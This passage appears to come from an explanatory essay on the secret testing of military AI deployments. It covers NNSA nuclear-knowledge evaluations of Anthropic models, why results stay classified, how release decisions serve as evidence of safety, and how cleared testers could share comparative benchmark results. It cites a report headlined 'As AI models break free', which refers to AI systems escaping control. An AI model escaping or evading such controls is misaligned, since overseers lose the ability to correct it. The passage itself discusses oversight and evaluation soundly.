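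None of this shows that officials have broken their promise. They promised future testing, at the launch of a project that may have had few results to report. Press releases also don't usually include error rates, and militaries tend to disclose little about their programmes whether tests go well or badly. An outsider can fairly write that the Pentagon has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network and that the announcement includes no results or pass marks, but not that Agent Network is untested.

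### Tests that only cleared people can read

Unlike outsiders, testers with the right clearance and a need to know could query the military version, with its real instructions and data, and watch officers use it. They could also recognise dangerous answers that an ordinary expert would miss.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A physicist without a clearance could ask a model how to build a bomb but might not know whether the answer would work, while the agency's experts would. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company doesn't publish the results, and the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

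There are strong reasons for this secrecy. A well-designed question can reveal which step in making a weapon is hard. Publishing that a model answered a question correctly is also dangerous, because anyone who has the model could ask it the same question and know that its answer works. Even if the questions were kept secret, detailed scores might lead a weapons programme to the most helpful model. Detailed results for Agent Network would likewise help an enemy.

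When a company releases a model after a secret test, the release is some evidence that the result was good. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the company would have held the model back after a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that testers object to nine in ten dangerous models and to no safe ones. If the company always holds back a model when testers object, a released model has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the company ignores half of the objections, the chance is about 6 percent. If it ignores all of them, the release is no evidence of safety, and the chance stays at 10 percent. This suggests that the most useful thing to publish about a secret test is the company's rule for acting on the result, which reveals nothing about weapons.

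Even less is known about another private arrangement. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. The details of a filter may need to stay secret, but if the measures themselves are also secret, outsiders can't check whether a company has adopted them or whether they apply to the versions it sells to the military.

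Cleared testers could help outside researchers at little risk by running public benchmarks on the military version and reporting how it compares with the commercial one. They could report, for example, that the military version came within five points of the commercial one on eight of ten tests, and whether it refused more or less often, without naming the programme or publishing the scores. Researchers would then have some basis for applying the commercial model's system card to the military version. They would still need separate evidence about the operators and the enemy, which these benchmarks don't cover.
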